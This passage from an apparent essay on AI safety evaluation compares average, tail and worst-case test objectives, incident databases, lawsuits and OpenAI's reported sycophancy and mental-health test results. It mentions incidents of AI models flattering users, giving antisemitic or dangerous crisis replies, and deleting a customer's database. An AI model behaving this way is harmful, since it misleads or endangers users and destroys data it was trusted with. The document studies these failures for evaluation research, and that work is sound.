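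The target draws its answer from $p(y\mid x,s)$, where $s$ is the standing instructions. The update changed $s$, so any test from before the update would have measured a different system. Changing the objective can't correct for that. CVaR protects against a shift in how common each prompt is, but only if the model keeps answering each prompt in the same way.

A quick test of Grok with the new instructions might have exposed the problem. If 1% of its replies to hostile posts were antisemitic, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one. A failure that common would have shown up whether the objective was an average, a tail measure or a worst-output search. The 1% rate is a guess, because xAI's apology included no such test result.

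Developers also change system prompts to fix problems. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday night as its first response to the flattering update. Such a change can alter a chatbot's behaviour within hours, which leaves little time for a long test.

### Fitting an objective to a known failure

With invented rates and severities for the four failures, the objectives give the following results.

| Failure | Share of cases | Harm in each | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1% | Worst case |
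|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous replies in a crisis | 0.005% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Deleted database | 0.001% | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 100 |
| Changed instruction, tested beforehand | 0% | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flattery ranks first under the mean, dangerous replies rank first under CVaR and the worst case, and all three objectives miss the changed instruction. These results follow from the numbers in the second and third columns, which nobody has measured, although they fit the intuition that averages suit common, mild failures and tail measures suit rare, serious ones.

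Changing how failures are scored can reverse their ranking. If a dangerous reply in a crisis counts as 3,000 instead of 1,000, it ranks first on the mean as well. If the judge's scale stops at 10, the dangerous reply's CVaR falls to 0.5 and flattery ranks first on that measure. Someone who already knows which failure occurred can nearly always find a scale, a tail fraction and a unit of scoring that would have ranked it high.

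Suppose an analyst checks 20 versions of a test against four past incidents, and each version has a 25% chance of ranking any given incident among its most serious findings by luck. If the analyst can pick a different version for each incident, the chance of matching all four by luck is 99%. If a single version has to match all four, the chance is about 8%. The real figures would differ because versions of a test usually give related results, but the freedom to choose a version afterwards always makes a match less impressive.

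This comparison also leaves out releases that caused no incident. A sycophancy test that flagged the April update would be much less useful if it had flagged the earlier updates just as strongly.

### What incident databases count

Larger collections of incidents reduce the temptation to pick convenient examples. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors review them and group those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically searches news articles and sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have.

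Both depend heavily on journalists, who prefer events that are dramatic, new and easy to explain, such as a deleted database followed by an apology from the chief executive. Poor medical advice may never reach a newspaper, because the patient may not connect the illness with a chatbot. Entries can also cover very different amounts of harm. The flattering update and the database deletion are each a single event, although the first reached a large share of ChatGPT's users and the second hurt one customer.

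This bias favours the worst-output objective. An attacker with that objective searches for the most shocking thing a model can do, and journalists look for something similar. The attacker's findings might therefore match an incident database well even if common, dull failures did most of the harm.

Counts of incidents also say little without usage figures. If people use a model $u$ times, each use causes an incident with probability $p$, and someone reports a fraction $g$ of the incidents, the expected number of reports is

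$$R=u\,p\,g$$

Suppose model A has ten reported incidents and model B has two. If people use A 50 times as much as B and report the same share of incidents for each, A's incident rate per use is a tenth of B's. If A's incidents are instead twice as likely to be reported because its developer is famous, its rate is a twentieth of B's.

Underreporting also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If a fraction $g$ of incidents becomes public, then after $n$ uses with no reported incident, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about $3/(ng)$ instead of $3/n$. If only one incident in 1,000 becomes public, a million uses without a report are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents.

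Lawsuits are better documented than most news stories, but counting them raises the same problems. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general who coordinated their cases, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. One of the other five concerned the collection of children's data, not what ChatGPT told them. The complaints therefore represent far fewer than 13 independent failures.

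Where people live also affects who sues. The Lebanese father's case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits in California and the first from the Middle East, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). ChatGPT has users all over the world, so the lack of earlier cases from the region probably reflects access to American lawyers more than where harm occurs. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible in these cases, so the claims remain allegations.

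Incident records are most useful for showing that a kind of harm exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that scams, blackmail and other crimes that use AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

### Comparing test scores with what happened later

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made before release with replies flagged afterwards, but did not compare them with harm. OpenAI's 2025 publications allow a similar but rougher comparison. For four behaviours, the company reported how much a new model improved on a test of difficult cases and in real use.

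| Behaviour | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 64% | 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) |
| Poor replies to signs of psychosis or mania | 89% | 65% |
| Poor replies about suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Poor replies to emotional reliance | 94% | 80% |

The first row compares average sycophancy scores on the test with the share of sycophantic replies in an early A/B test. The other three compare the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, and their test results show the fall in the share of replies that failed. In all four rows, an average over difficult cases correctly indicated a large improvement. It was less reliable for comparing improvements. The test showed a much bigger gain for psychosis and mania than for suicide and self-harm, but the estimated gains in real use were the same.

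This is weaker evidence than a blind forecast. OpenAI used the same definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to measure it, both on the test and in real use. If those definitions left out some kind of harm, both columns could show progress while that harm continued. For suicide and self-harm, the improvement in real use also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time. The size of the improvement also depends on the test, as failures fell by only 44% and 47% on two older self-harm tests in the addendum.

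The comparison also concerns problems that OpenAI had already found and was trying to fix. It is harder to warn of a failure that nobody expects, as with the April update. To test the objectives fairly, developers would have to record a mean, a tail mean and a worst-output score for every release before anyone knew how it would turn out. They would then need usage figures and a list of incidents, graded for severity by people who hadn't seen the scores.

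Such a study would need many releases. If one release in 20 led to a serious incident, 100 releases would produce about five. If two objectives were equally good, and each incident was equally likely to favour either one, the first would still do better on all five incidents about 3% of the time and on at least four about 19% of the time. A result of four to one would therefore be weak evidence that one objective was better.
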